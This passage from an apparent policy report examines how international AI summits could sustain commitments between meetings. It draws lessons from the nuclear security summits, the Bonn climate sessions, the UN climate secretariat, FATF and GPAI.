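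The series ended in 2016, partly because leaders had what Holgate called "summit fatigue". The participants approved five action plans, for the UN, the IAEA, Interpol and two voluntary groups of countries, the Global Initiative to Combat Nuclear Terrorism and the Global Partnership against the Spread of Weapons and Materials of Mass Destruction. They also turned the network of sherpas into a Nuclear Security Contact Group, which would meet regularly to coordinate work on the remaining promises. Countries that had not attended the summits could join.

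Matthew Bunn, a nuclear security specialist at Harvard, criticised the plans within days. The Arms Control Association's *Summit Looks Ahead Amid Concerns* reported that he found "few steps beyond what those institutions are already doing".

An early test came that December, when ministers met at the IAEA. American diplomats had spent months urging countries to bring pledges, as they had to the summits, and largely failed. Holgate said the countries arguing in Vienna were essentially those that had been most active in the summits, so the agency's larger membership, about 170 countries, did not explain the failure. This suggests that the same governments gave more ground when their leaders were due to meet. But the United States was also between presidents that month, which probably made pledges harder to secure.

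For a time the five bodies had many activities to report. By mid-2018 Interpol was running three related projects, and the Global Initiative had held more than ten exercises and workshops, according to Kutchesfahani and colleagues. Some of this would have happened without a plan. Also in 2018, Holgate wrote that working-level officials often seemed to have forgotten their leaders' pledges.

Seven years later, in *Sustaining Attention on the Security of Nuclear Materials and Facilities*, Holgate (2025) described a much steeper decline and called the Contact Group "moribund". The Global Initiative had suspended its work because the United States and Russia could no longer lead it together. The Global Partnership had shifted its attention to chemical and biological threats. Summit promises had led to 11 IAEA documents that other countries could join, but only one, on insider threats, had gained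 a new member in five years. The IAEA carried out three expert review missions in 2024, down from five or six a year before the pandemic.

Roecker (2025), in *Nuclear Security Threat Assessment*, also describes how the subject dropped from discussions among heads of state to the lower levels of government bureaucracies. Roecker is a vice-president of NTI, and Holgate used to lead its programmes on nuclear materials, so both have reasons to want the subject to get more attention.

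NTI also publishes an index that scores countries on nuclear security. NTI's *Restore Forward Progress on Nuclear Security* reports that in the 2023 edition, the median score of countries with weapons-usable material fell by 2.5 points, the first fall in the index's history. Reporting declined too. Of 47 countries with significant nuclear facilities, only 24 had published anything on their progress in the previous two years. That share is far below the earlier 90%, though these are not exactly the countries that attended the summits. NTI's *Russia and United States Retreat from Nuclear Security* reports that the 2026 edition found those two countries retreating while 12 others stepped up their efforts.

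The end of the summits explains only part of this decline. Russia had already refused to attend the last one, and its invasion of Ukraine damaged cooperation far more widely. The pandemic moved money and attention to biological threats. Holgate also thinks part of the decline was natural, because the summits and earlier programmes had removed many risks for good.

Most of the results that lasted needed no further work. The uranium that left Ukraine has not gone back, and the ratified treaties are still in force. Training, expert reviews and progress reports needed fresh effort each year, and many of them faded. Most AI promises also need repeated effort. For example, a company that has promised to test its models has to test each new one.

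### Who negotiates for leaders at the AI summits

The AI summits have also used personal representatives, though their role is less clearly defined. De Zoete held the role for Britain at Bletchley and Seoul. For Paris, President Macron's special envoy, Anne Bouverot, introduced the summit's aims in the *Artificial Intelligence Action Summit Press Kit*. Gianotti has a similar role for Geneva, but she works for a whole cabinet rather than a single leader.

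All three represented governments that were hosting or helping to host. Public documents are much less clear about who spoke for the other leaders, or whether those people met regularly as a group. Governments exchanged at least one written draft before the New Delhi summit, the one in the EU Council's working paper. But ministries can exchange drafts without sherpas, so this doesn't show whether sherpas met regularly.

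There is also no public sign that AI sherpas have kept meeting as a group after a summit. The hosts stay in touch with each other, but that leaves out most of the governments that made commitments. Velasco and colleagues suggested interim meetings of ministers and technical experts to track progress on earlier commitments and prepare the next summit. Such meetings could establish which commitments had stalled, but reviving one might still take someone who can raise it with the country's leader.

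The series already has something close to gift baskets. At Bletchley, a smaller group of governments agreed on the statement about safety testing, and in Seoul the companies made commitments. Such arrangements become more useful as the summits grow. Britain capped its summit at 100 people from 30 countries, while Paris drew more than 1,000 people from over 100 countries. This made consensus much harder to reach, according to *France's AI Action Summit*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS. A government that rejects the main declaration, as the United States and the United Kingdom did in Paris, could still sign a narrower promise on testing.

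AI summits have not asked governments to bring written reports on what they have done. The Swiss could request such reports for the Geneva summit without creating a new institution. Some governments would object. Some also objected before the 2012 nuclear security summit in Seoul, but most of them sent a report anyway.

### Turnover, secrecy and the pull of the text

Sherpas depend on their leaders, so they tend to leave when their leaders do. Holgate worked on nuclear terrorism in Obama's White House from 2009 to 2016, which covered all four summits. She then served as an ambassador in Vienna until 20 January 2017, the day Donald Trump took office. Kees Nederlof, the Dutch sherpa, retired that July, so the Contact Group lost two of the people who knew the promises best within a year and a half of the final summit.

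Deputies can soften the loss if they already know the files, as Nederlof did. He had been a sous-sherpa for the summit in The Hague before he took over as sherpa. This works when the deputy is a career official, but less well when a new government replaces the whole team. The AI summits have no lasting group of sherpas, so a newcomer there has fewer experienced colleagues to ask.

The negotiations are mostly secret. Governments have good reasons for this, since a sherpa can give up a position more easily when nobody at home is watching. But outsiders then struggle to find out who weakened a promise, and officials who join later may not know why a sentence is so vague. The South African G20 Presidency recommended an online archive that would make final documents public and keep drafts in a secure area. This would help new sherpas if they had access to the secure area, but the public would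 learn little more than it knows now. Some of the story comes out eventually. In May 2026, six months after the Johannesburg summit, the *Leaders' Declaration Analysis Report* (2026) from the Institute for Economic Justice, a South African research group, examined the politics behind the declaration.

A harder problem is that sherpas have to finish a declaration before the leaders arrive, but governments usually have no deadline for carrying it out. Each sherpa also wants a few lines to show at home. The text gained 59 commitments in the final weeks before Johannesburg, but Kirton rated 70% of the final total as weak. Governments mostly promised to continue what they were already doing, and very few commitments required anyone to monitor or report on the results.

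The nuclear sherpas faced the same temptation, and it weakened their communiqués. They achieved more with the house gifts because a leader needed something to announce, and the sherpa had to get a ministry to act before the next meeting. The design of the summits created that pressure, and it disappeared when they ended, even though the Contact Group included many of the same people.

G20 members have asked for more sherpa meetings that don't involve negotiating a text, mainly to explore subjects on which consensus has become difficult. These meetings would also give sherpas time to ask each other what happened to the previous year's promises.

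## Working groups and mid-year negotiating sessions

For the AI summits, sherpas have bargained mostly over material prepared by temporary working groups. The UN climate talks have permanent bodies instead, where governments meet for about two weeks every June, even if the last conference ended badly.

### Five groups for Paris

France set up a working group for each of the summit's five themes. It told other EU governments that Anne Bouverot, the president's envoy, was running the preparations with five thematic envoys who worked with the groups, and that she regularly updated an international steering committee (Council of the European Union, *AI Action Summit*, 2024). The groups began work in June 2024, eight months before the summit. More than 800 people from governments, companies, research and campaign groups took part, according to the French foreign ministry's *AI Action Summit*.

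Other governments helped lead the working groups. Kroet (2025), in *France’s artificial intelligence summit aims to put EU on the map*, lists Brazil and Morocco for public interest AI; Italy for the future of work; the European Commission for innovation and culture; India and Canada for global governance; and South Korea and the United Kingdom for trust in AI. The two previous summit hosts therefore led the group that took over the subject of safety, but the British government still refused to sign the Paris statement.

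The governance group left the fullest public account of its work. It met for seven months and had members from 29 states, six international organisations, seven technology companies and ten civil society organisations. Its final co-chairs, an Indian official and a French ambassador, described the results as provisional (Singh and Verdier, in *Statement on International Artificial Intelligence Governance*). Members agreed on a list of subjects that AI governance should cover, but their talks on making different countries' standards and policies work together were inconclusive.

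The group also compiled a review of existing governance initiatives, using self-reported information from the organisations running them. The rapporteurs decided not to publish it because they had neither the capacity nor the authority to check the entries. They left it with the group's members and with UN officials working on related subjects, so an official in Geneva has to know the review exists and ask someone for a copy. With a few researchers and a second year, the group might have checked the entries and published them.

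The public interest group's subject led to a more durable result. France had hoped to launch a platform to help countries build up their AI skills and resources, and techUK's *What were the outcomes of the Paris AI Action Summit?* lists Current AI, a platform and incubator for public interest AI, among the outcomes. Current AI's founding members, including Kenya, Germany and Chile, have a reason to maintain it, unlike former members of a dissolved working group.

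### Seven groups for New Delhi

India had less time. It led all seven of its working groups, each with two other countries as co-chairs, and planned at least three online meetings and one hybrid meeting per group from November 2025. The group on inclusion, which India led with Switzerland and Nigeria, first met online for ninety minutes on Monday 17 November, thirteen weeks before the summit opened. The Embassy of India in Lima published the invitation in *Cumbre sobre el impacto de la IA en la India 2026* (2025) on the Saturday before. Peruvian officials who relied on that notice had two days to prepare for a meeting that began at 6:30 a.m. in Lima.

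The groups were also very large. IIT Madras, an engineering institute that helped with the preparations, reported that Mohammad Safirulla, the Indian official who signed the invitation, said each group had experts from 112 countries and international organisations. If half of them had joined a ninety-minute call, each could have spoken for about a minute and a half. Most of the drafting must have happened outside such calls, probably among the co-chairs and their staff.

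Longer meetings followed. The group on safe and trusted AI held a closed meeting in Chennai on 11 December, with some members attending online (Digital India's *IIT Madras and IndiaAI Mission to Host Global Conclave*). Groups also met in Mumbai, Chennai and Hyderabad in January. Bengaluru hosted a meeting on 20 January, less than four weeks before the summit (Digital India's *AI Impact Summit Working Group Meeting in Bengaluru*, 2026).

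Every group delivered something. The table draws on the declaration as published by India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026).

| Group | Main product | Work needed after the summit |
|---|---|---|
| Democratising AI resources | Charter for the Democratic Diffusion of AI | Occasional revision |
| Economic growth and social good | Global AI Impact Commons, a collection of successful uses | Continuous upkeep |
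| Safe and trusted AI | Trusted AI Commons, a collection of tools, tests and good practice | Continuous upkeep |
| Science | International Network of AI for Science Institutions | Continuous coordination |
| Inclusion for social empowerment | Platform for exchanging knowledge | Continuous upkeep |
| Human capital | Principles for reskilling and a workforce playbook | Occasional revision |
| Resilience, innovation and efficiency | Principles for efficient AI and an infrastructure playbook | Occasional revision |

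Far fewer governments and organisations directly backed an individual product than endorsed the whole declaration. The charter has 25 endorsers, according to Singh, Bharadwaj and colleagues (2026) in *For People, Planet, and Progress*, an essay collection from the think tank Carnegie India. *Strategic outcomes of the India AI Summit* (2026), in the Indian magazine Organiser, gives 24 for the reskilling principles. These shorter lists are a better place to start looking for governments willing to work on these subjects.

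Four of the seven products need people to run them. Singh and colleagues examined one, the Global AI Impact Commons, which records how a use of AI worked, what it cost and what another country would need to copy it. They think someone must verify new submissions and update old entries, and that the collection will become an unreliable archive without a permanent host institution and stable funding. They also want it to include failures, which governments are less likely to submit unprompted.

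None of the seven groups appears to have met since the summit. *Multistakeholder Promises and Power Gaps in Global AI Summits* (Hickok, Mohan and colleagues, 2026) points out that their results are on the IndiaAI website, but that nobody has the job of tracking them until the next meeting. The paper also found that civil society groups had gained more chances to speak in New Delhi without gaining much influence over decisions.

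Some knowledge may carry over through the co-chairs. Switzerland and the UAE, the next two hosts, each co-chaired one of India's groups, so officials in both governments know at least one group's products first-hand. But Switzerland's group dealt with inclusion, and one of the Swiss government's two priorities for Geneva is trustworthy and safe AI. The Swiss will need help on that subject from the people who ran a different group.

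### How the climate talks prepare a decision

The 1992 UN climate convention created two subsidiary bodies, both open to all 198 of its parties. The Subsidiary Body for Scientific and Technological Advice deals with science, technology and measurement methods. The Subsidiary Body for Implementation deals with reporting, budgets and support for poorer countries. They meet in Bonn each June and again at the annual conference. They can adopt conclusions about their own work, but on anything larger they send a draft to the conference, which decides.

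The sessions are large, with 9,206 registered participants at the June 2026 meeting, including 4,198 government delegates, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 8–18 June 2026* (2026). The Bulletin has long reported on UN environmental talks.

On the first day, governments adopt an agenda. The chairs then send each item to a contact group or to informal consultations, which have looser procedures. Two diplomats lead each set of talks, usually one from a richer country and one from a poorer country. In June 2026, a German and a South African led the talks on a programme to speed up emission cuts. The pair listen to everyone's views, then write an informal note setting out the options. If nobody objects, they turn the note into a draft. Delegates then work through the bracketed words line by line.

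Delegates call a draft without brackets "clean". On 17 June 2026 they debated at length whether to record that some drafts on the Adaptation Fund, which pays for protection against climate damage, were clean (Earth Negotiations Bulletin, 2026). A government that accepts the label will find it harder to reopen the text in November.

Governments decide by consensus, partly because they have never agreed on a voting rule. That disagreement has kept them from adopting the convention's rules of procedure, so they apply the other draft rules provisionally and take decisions when the chair sees no formal objection. A single delegation can therefore usually stop a text, although the chair has some room to judge how serious an objection is.

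The rule that delegates call rule 16 carries unfinished items forward to the next session's agenda but does not preserve any work on them. Unless governments also agree to forward a draft or an informal note, the next session starts "from scratch", in the words of Earth Negotiations Bulletin. The most useful product of a June session is therefore often an unfinished document that everyone accepts as a starting point.

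### Nine years on the carbon-market rules

Article 6 of the 2015 Paris Agreement allows a country to pay for emission cuts abroad and count them towards its own target. Article 6.2 covers deals made directly between countries, Article 6.4 creates a market under UN supervision, and a third part covers cooperation without markets. The agreement only outlined these arrangements, and negotiators spent the next nine years on the rules.

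The hardest technical question was double counting. Suppose Ghana cuts its emissions by one million tonnes and sells the cut to Switzerland. If both countries subtract a million tonnes from their totals, the accounts show two million tonnes of cuts when only one million took place. To prevent this, Ghana must add the million tonnes back to its own total, which negotiators call a corresponding adjustment. Brazil argued that sellers in the UN-supervised market should not have to make one, at least at first.

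Another dispute was over the large stock of unsold credits left by an earlier UN market, the Clean Development Mechanism. The countries holding these credits wanted buyers to be able to use them towards the new targets. Opponents feared that cheap credits for past projects would replace new emissions cuts.

| Years | Work between conferences | What the conferences did |
|---|---|---|
| 2016–2018 | Officials turned governments' written views into draft rules | Katowice (2018) adopted most of the other Paris rules but not these |
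| 2019 | Bonn passed on drafts with the main disputes still in brackets | Madrid ended without agreement |
| 2020–2021 | The pandemic cancelled the 2020 session; online talks in 2021 explored options but took no formal decisions | Glasgow (2021) settled double counting, old credits and a levy for adaptation |
| 2022–2023 | Officials worked on registries, reporting and methods | Sharm el-Sheikh (2022) agreed some details; Dubai (2023) ended without agreement on the markets |
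| 2024 | Bonn postponed to 2028 the question of credits for avoided emissions; a supervisory body adopted technical standards in October | Baku completed the rules |

In Glasgow, governments agreed that a seller must make the adjustment for every credit it authorises another country to use towards a target. Credits from older projects could count towards countries' first Paris targets if the projects had been registered since the start of 2013. Governments also set aside 5% of the credits from the UN-supervised market for the Adaptation Fund. Each of these points affected who would pay, and officials in Bonn lacked the authority to concede them. Ministers from Singapore and Norway led the consultations that produced the agreement.

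Two weeks was too short for the ministers to write the accounting rules themselves, but they could choose between detailed options because officials had spent years defining a credit, designing reports and listing ways to calculate an adjustment. The June sessions worked well for reducing the number of options and much less well for choosing between the last few.

The Article 6.4 Supervisory Body, a panel of twelve members, did some of the work that full negotiations could not finish. It had twice sent governments recommendations on how to calculate credits and on projects that remove carbon dioxide from the air, and both times governments failed to approve them. In October 2024 the panel adopted its texts as standards on its own authority, and governments took note of them on the first day in Baku. This saved time, but some delegates complained that it had left them out of an important decision.

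The rules took eight annual conferences and eight mid-year sessions, one of them online, to negotiate. It is hard to say how much of the delay came from the procedure. Brazil's objection alone held up part of the text for several years. A vote could have prevented that, but a country that loses a vote on a voluntary market can stay out of the market.

Work also continued after the rules were complete. In June 2026 governments met again in Bonn to discuss how to pay for the Article 6.2 registry, expert reviews and training. The climate convention's secretariat put approved spending at about $10.7 million and available money at $2.1 million, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin. By then countries had submitted 48 cooperative arrangements. African countries wanted to use the convention's core budget, the EU preferred fees, and Arab countries wanted voluntary contributions. The delegates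 asked the chair to prepare a document for November. The University of Eastern Finland's *SB64* noted that attention was moving from the rules to whether they would lead to real emission cuts.

### Fights over the agenda

Each agenda item gets a room, two people to run the talks and a written record, and it is renewed automatically if the talks fail. Governments therefore fight over the agenda before they discuss substance.

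The worst case was in June 2013. Russia, Belarus and Ukraine wanted a new agenda item on how the climate talks make decisions, after the chair of the previous conference had declared a text adopted over Russia's objection. Other governments refused, and the Subsidiary Body for Implementation did no substantive work that session. The conference later took up the subject, which is still on its agenda. Chatterjee and Kung list it among the three items governments carried forward from Antalya.

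At the June 2023 climate talks, governments did not adopt an agenda until the evening of 14 June, one day before the session ended. The EU had asked for an item on speeding up emission cuts, and a group of developing countries that includes China and India wanted an item on finance from rich countries in return. The adopted agenda included neither. Delegates had negotiated on other subjects under a provisional agenda, so they did not lose nine days of talks, but that work would have had no formal standing without the last-minute deal.

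The 2025 session started more than a day and a half late, according to e-mc2.gr's *Bonn Bulletin*. Developing countries had asked for one agenda item on rich countries' duty to provide climate finance and another on trade measures such as the EU's carbon border charge. The delay was short for a two-week session, but the mood did not recover. Devex's *Special edition* described two weeks of procedural fights, with progress stalled on nearly every track.

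Brazil got around the problem at its conference that November by taking the contested subjects off the formal agenda and holding separate consultations on them. ECIU's *COP30*, an assessment by a British think tank, calls this fairly skilful. The consultations later led to the conference's main decision. The method works only if governments trust the presidency to give their subject a fair hearing, because they give up the protection of a formal agenda item.

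### Bonn in June 2026

Governments adopted both agendas on the first day of the 2026 session, faster than in any recent year. They left two items on national reports on hold and postponed five others to make time for urgent subjects.

The arguments about procedure came later. Delegates discussed the emissions programme on nine days. The two facilitators offered draft conclusions, a note containing only headings, and a summary of what governments had said. Russia and several groups of developing countries rejected the summary as incomplete and partly outside the programme's mandate. The heads of delegation met on the last evening but also failed to reach agreement. According to *Bonn climate talks* (Gabbatiss and Lempriere, 2026), governments could not even agree on a text of five points, most of them about continuing to work.

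Delegates argued constantly about what earlier decisions allowed. India and Egypt opposed extending the emissions programme because its mandate referred to "this critical decade". In another room, Chile cited a decision more than twenty years old to defend discussing research needs. Earth Negotiations Bulletin reported that some countries opposed a summary of views on emissions because nobody had asked for it, while wanting a report on a trade dialogue that nobody had yet asked for either. In one group, so many delegates raised points of order that the facilitators left the room to get advice.

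Results in Bonn were an imperfect guide to what happened five months later.

| Subject | Bonn, June 2026 | Antalya, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Host of the Climate Technology Centre | UN Environment Programme selected | Decision adopted |
| Support for workers in the energy transition | Package of texts agreed | Decision adopted |
| Adaptation Fund | Board membership left open | Decision adopted, with a new 17-member board |
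| Global goal on adaptation | No agreed text | Decision adopted |
| Programme to speed up emission cuts | No agreed text | No agreement |
| Side effects of climate policies on other countries | No agreed text | No agreement |

The Antalya results come from Chatterjee and Kung, who call many of the decisions weak, and from Hürriyet Daily News, which gives the size of the fund's board. All three subjects with some agreed text from June reached a decision, but of the three without any, only the adaptation goal did. Six subjects are too few to prove much, and some probably did better at both meetings because they were easier. Still, the adaptation goal shows that a subject can reach a decision after a failed June session. The emissions programme failed twice because governments disagreed about what it was for, and more drafting time would not have changed that.

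Governments have noticed that the process is overloaded. In a contact group on future meetings, they discussed grouping events together, limiting attendance at the annual conference, holding online consultations before sessions and trimming the agenda. Latin American countries proposed a review by outside experts, which Arab countries opposed. South Africa objected to removing agenda items arbitrarily. A proposal to encourage each country to register no more than 500 extra delegates also met resistance. The group asked for written views and a paper from the secretariat, and postponed the question of efficiency to June 2027.

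One small item shows how agendas grow. For more than twenty years, governments had only taken note of an annual report on cooperation with other international organisations. In 2025 some of them wanted a fuller discussion, partly to connect the UN treaties on climate, nature and desertification. By June 2026 the item had its own facilitators and had been discussed in at least four meetings. Governments could not agree on whether to continue it, so under the rules it went onto the next agenda automatically.

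### Copenhagen and Cancún

How much good preparation helps also depends on how the hosts use it. The best-known evidence comes from the climate conferences in Copenhagen in December 2009 and Cancún in December 2010. The participants and most of the subjects were the same, but Copenhagen ended in uproar and Cancún in agreement.

Copenhagen had more preparation than Cancún, with five negotiating sessions in 2009 before the conference compared with four in 2010. By the summer of 2009, however, governments had added so many proposals that the main draft was about 200 pages long, too long to finish in a two-week conference.

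The Danish government had meanwhile prepared a text of its own and shown it to a few countries. A newspaper published a version early in the conference, and many developing countries concluded that the real negotiation was taking place without them. During the second week, the Danish prime minister took over as chair from his more experienced colleague Connie Hedegaard. On the last day, the leaders of a small group of countries wrote the Copenhagen Accord. Most delegations saw it only once it was finished. Several objected, including Bolivia, Venezuela, Sudan and Tuvalu, and the conference took note of the accord instead of adopting it.

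Mexico spent 2010 repairing relations. Its diplomats consulted widely, including with governments that had opposed the accord, and promised that there would be no secret Mexican text. In Cancún, the foreign minister, Patricia Espinosa, asked pairs of ministers from richer and poorer countries to work on the hardest subjects and kept reporting to the full conference. Delegates applauded when she presented a compromise on the last night. Only Bolivia objected. Espinosa noted the objection, said that consensus did not give one country a veto, and declared the agreements adopted.

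The political scientist Kai Monheim compared the two presidencies in *How Effective Negotiation Management Promotes Multilateral Cooperation* (2015), drawing on interviews with negotiators and organisers. He concluded that agreement becomes more likely when organisers are open about the process and include all the main groups, and when the people in charge are capable and trusted. It also helps if delegates have settings where they can discuss a problem as well as trade concessions. He found similar patterns in negotiations on trade and on genetically modified organisms. He did not claim that good management is enough when governments' interests are too far apart.

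Other changes between the two conferences helped Mexico. Governments expected less in 2010, and fewer leaders had their reputations at stake. Many negotiators feared that a second failure would end the UN talks. Above all, the leaders in Copenhagen had already settled several main points, including a limit of 2°C on warming and a goal of $100 billion a year in climate finance by 2020. Cancún brought both into a formal UN decision. Mexico's management therefore probably did more to make governments accept the deal than to change its content. That was still a large effect, since much the same content had failed to win acceptance a year before.

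Espinosa's ruling over Bolivia showed that a chair with enough support can overcome a single objection, but other governments could no longer be sure that their own objections would count. A similar ruling against Russia two years later led directly to the lost session of June 2013.

### What a mid-year session is worth

Small countries gain the most from the model used in the climate talks. Few of them could get a one-on-one meeting with the leaders of the United States or China at a summit, but in Bonn they can speak on every item and work together. The Alliance of Small Island States and the group of least developed countries each had a detailed position on how to fund Article 6, including which fees would be unfair to poorer users. Delegations of three or four people still struggle, because many groups meet at the same time and a country that misses a meeting may find the text changed.

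Governments also get negotiators who know the subject and each other. The same officials return year after year, and a newcomer can learn on a minor item before taking on a hard one. The AI working groups had little chance to develop this kind of experience in three months of mostly online meetings.

The drawback of regular sessions is that they create more work. Each one ends with requests for papers, workshops and further talks, and delegates have a reason to keep items open to use as bargaining chips later. Because decisions require consensus, dropping an item is as hard as reaching agreement on it. This may be worth the trouble for a text with legal force, since governments will live with the wording for decades. The AI declarations are voluntary and short, and two weeks of arguing over disputed wording would probably make them weaker still.

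A mid-year meeting on AI could focus on results instead. In May 2026, more than 65 people from governments, companies, research and civil society met online with the Swiss communications office to discuss the Geneva summit (Global Network Initiative, *Collective Stewardship*, 2026). They asked for working groups open to outsiders, a public register of commitments with a named owner and timeline for each, and reviews halfway between summits. Several pointed to the Internet Governance Forum, a UN meeting whose participants work in groups during the year without negotiating a treaty.

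The Swiss officials told the workshop that they wanted to help the series continue its work from one summit to the next. They were considering how to give it a more formal structure without duplicating the UN's own dialogue on AI, but had made no firm promise about working groups or reviews. The halfway point between the New Delhi and Geneva summits, in late October 2026, apparently passed without a review of what India's seven working groups had produced.

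## Standing secretariats

The halfway review that apparently never took place in October 2026 would have been routine work for a secretariat. Its staff would have asked the chairs of India's seven working groups what had become of each product, followed up with those who did not answer, and passed the replies to the Swiss. The AI summits have no such staff, so the job falls to any official in Bern or New Delhi who has time.

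### A year in the office

Much of a secretariat's work is clerical and follows the summit calendar. After a summit, the staff finish the minutes, confirm which version of each text is final, and file the drafts with a list of who endorsed what. They list each promise in the declaration with the government responsible and a date. In the following months, they send reminders, collect reports and write the background papers that governments have asked for. As the next summit approaches, they circulate drafts and record who proposed each change.

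A new host also needs a briefing. Minutes help, but the host's team will mostly want to know things that officials rarely write down, such as why one delegation objected to a word that looked harmless. Someone who has worked on three summits can explain such things in a phone call.

Brookings' *What got lost in the global AI summit circuit* points to the budget and visa barriers of meeting in Geneva, one of the world's most expensive cities, and calls for support for the participants who need it most. A host can pay for travel, but it then also decides who receives funding. At the climate talks, the secretariat runs a voluntary fund that helps delegates from poorer countries attend, whoever holds the presidency.

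Most secretariats are small. Debre and Dijkstra (2020), in *Institutional design for a post-liberal order*, distinguish offices that only prepare meetings, translate, give legal advice and handle publicity from larger ones that also help write and carry out policy. They set the threshold at 50 staff. In their data, the Wassenaar Arrangement, which coordinates controls on arms exports, had 13 staff for 42 member states.

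Volunteers have taken on some of this work for the AI summits. In *Building Momentum from Delhi to Geneva*, the non-profit Partnership on AI promised to hold regular calls before the Geneva summit and to track progress on past and future summit commitments. This is useful, but as an outsider, the organisation can only ask governments for information. Large technology companies founded it, so it will also be tracking promises made by some of its founders.

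### Three levels of secretariat

Velasco and colleagues set out three levels. Two of their examples involve the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a Paris-based body of mostly rich countries that collects data and writes policy standards. The OECD helps the G20 and hosts the Global Partnership on AI (GPAI), a group of governments that promotes responsible AI.

| Level | How it works | Advantages | Drawbacks | Examples |
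|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light coordination | The host's officials do most of the work, perhaps with a small working group | Cheap and quick to adapt; the host stays in control | Patchy records, uneven quality, harder with many members | G7, G20 troika |
| Hybrid | A core team stays for several summits and each host adds its own people | Some memory, steady operations, room to grow | Needs continuing money and coordination | OECD's work for the G20 |
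| Formal secretariat | A permanent office works independently of any host | Strongest continuity, expertise, neutral tracking of promises | Expensive, slow to negotiate, open to influence from whoever houses it | OECD for GPAI, UN and ASEAN secretariats |

They recommend the hybrid, which starts with a core team and lets governments add people and duties if the membership or the agenda grows. To set up a formal office, governments would have to agree on money, staff and control before they knew what help they wanted. A gradual start lets them build trust and find out. Meanwhile, each host keeps much of its freedom over the agenda and the invitations.

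This is sensible, but the hybrid has the least precedent of the three levels. Velasco and colleagues give only one example, which they call controversial. The example also fits poorly, because OECD staff answer to the OECD's members, which do not include several G20 countries. The case for a core team therefore rests mostly on the weaknesses of the alternatives.

### The UN climate secretariat

The office in Bonn that serves the climate talks is a large, formal secretariat. Article 8 of the 1992 climate convention created it and lists its duties. Its staff of about 450 arrange the sessions, pass on the reports that countries submit, help developing countries compile theirs, and coordinate with other international bodies. They answer to the annual conference of governments. The UN Secretary-General appoints their head, the executive secretary, after consulting the conference.

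The staff add up the national climate plans and publish what the total would mean for emissions. Governments decide what to conclude from it, and the staff have no power to tell a country that it has done too little.

Governments agreed a core budget of €81.5 million for 2026 and 2027, about 10% more than for the previous two years. They pay on a scale based on the UN's, which assigned the largest share, 22%, to the United States and 20% to China. When the American government stopped paying in 2025, Michael Bloomberg's charity offered to cover the gap. Much of the remaining work depends on voluntary contributions, which often fall short.

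This office keeps the climate talks from starting over with each presidency. The same staff managed the documents, legal advice and timetable when Brazil handed over to Türkiye. The Antalya conference still ended without a pact. The staff could give both presiding governments the exact language on fossil fuels from earlier texts, but they could not get Saudi Arabia and the EU to agree on wording.

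### The Financial Action Task Force

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which sets standards against money laundering and terrorist financing, is a closer model for the AI summits. G7 leaders called for it at their Paris summit in July 1989, and it began with 16 members. It has no treaty, and an article on the academic website E-International Relations classes it as an informal intergovernmental organisation, although it has had an office for decades.

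FATF soon had a clear task. Within a year its members had agreed forty recommendations, and governments later began to assess each other against them. A team of experts from several countries examines a country's laws and how well they work. Secretariat staff support the teams and help keep their judgements consistent. The plenary, where all the members sit, then approves the team's report. A country with serious weaknesses can end up on a public "grey list", which makes foreign banks more cautious about dealing with it.

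The secretariat of the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) has its offices at the OECD in Paris, but FATF is a separate body and its members direct the work. The plenary normally meets three times a year and decides by consensus. A president from one of the member governments serves for two years. The OECD handles administration for the staff of several dozen, so FATF could hire people without first needing a treaty. Member countries, including those outside the OECD, pay on the OECD's scale, which is based on the size of each economy.

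For its first thirty years, FATF also had a temporary mandate, which ministers kept renewing until they made it open-ended in 2019. By then it had around 40 members and had inspired a network of regional bodies that apply its standards in most of the world.

FATF's staff check countries against an agreed list of standards, and a bad result can cost a country money. The AI summits have no such list, and there is no penalty for breaking their declarations. A summit secretariat the size of FATF's would have much less to do until governments agreed on something specific to check.

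### The Global Partnership on AI

GPAI began with more structure of its own and later gave some of it up. Canada and France proposed the partnership in 2018, and it started work in June 2020 with 15 members. It had a council of ministers, a steering committee that included people from outside government, and centres of expertise in Montreal and Paris that supported its projects. The OECD housed a small secretariat from the start.

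In July 2024 the members combined GPAI with the OECD's own work on AI. The new partnership kept the GPAI name and had 44 members. Countries outside the OECD, such as India and Singapore, take part on equal terms. *Turning AI ambition into action*, which the OECD published before the New Delhi summit, listed a ministerial-level GPAI council in New Delhi on 20 February 2026, with South Korea and Singapore as co-chairs. The OECD also planned to give the summit's working group on human capital material on skills needs and training gaps.

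OECD staff already do some of the work of a summit secretariat, but only for parts of the programme. They have years of experience with AI policy and can start without a new treaty. However, GPAI has lost some of its separate identity under the OECD. Governments that want the summits to concentrate on frontier AI might worry that the same would happen to the summits, since the OECD's work ranges from farming to job training.

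Velasco and colleagues mention GPAI's early design when they warn that steering groups that mix governments with outsiders can be ineffective if the outsiders have no real influence.

### Whether an office keeps an institution alive

Supporters of a secretariat expect it to keep a forum going when governments lose interest. Political scientists have looked for this effect in older organisations.

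Julia Gray's *Life, Death, or Zombie?* (2018) studied 70 organisations that promote free trade among their members, using data from 1948 to 2013. She used a standard model to predict trade between two countries from the size of their economies, the distance between them and ties such as a shared language. She classed an organisation as alive in a given year if it had met and its members traded at least as much as predicted, and as a "zombie" if it was still active but its members traded less. She classed it as dead if the *Yearbook of International Organizations* listed it as inactive or did not list it. About 52% were alive, 38% were zombies and 10% were dead.

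Gray then tested whether good staff made a difference. She could not measure staff quality directly, so she used the US State Department's hardship pay rate for the city where each secretariat is based. The rate was zero in Brussels, 25% in Jakarta and 50% in Freetown. Organisations based in harder cities were more likely to be zombies, while those whose staff had real authority were more likely to be alive. One of her examples is the Caribbean Community, whose secretariat is in Georgetown, Guyana. According to a report it commissioned, the organisation had once attracted the best candidates but later struggled to fill senior posts.

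Debre and Dijkstra studied a wider range of organisations, covering 150 founded since 1815. By 2014, 36 had died, 16 had been replaced by a successor and 9 had become part of another body. The clearest predictor of death was a small staff. Organisations with more than 50 staff had roughly a quarter to a tenth of the risk of dying at any given time that smaller ones had (the estimated coefficients run from −1.46 to −2.32, and a coefficient β multiplies the risk by e^β). Only four large organisations died, including the League of Nations. Flexibility clauses in treaties, such as rules for withdrawal or amendment, made no clear difference.

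Governments nevertheless keep creating forums without a secretariat. *The Supply of Informal International Governance* (Manulak and Snidal) counts 27 informal intergovernmental organisations in 1990 and more than 140 some thirty years later, while the number of formal ones grew only from 320 to 340. *Cooperation under Autonomy* (Vabulas and Snidal, 2020) defines informal intergovernmental organisations as high-level groups of at least three states that meet repeatedly without a treaty or secretariat.

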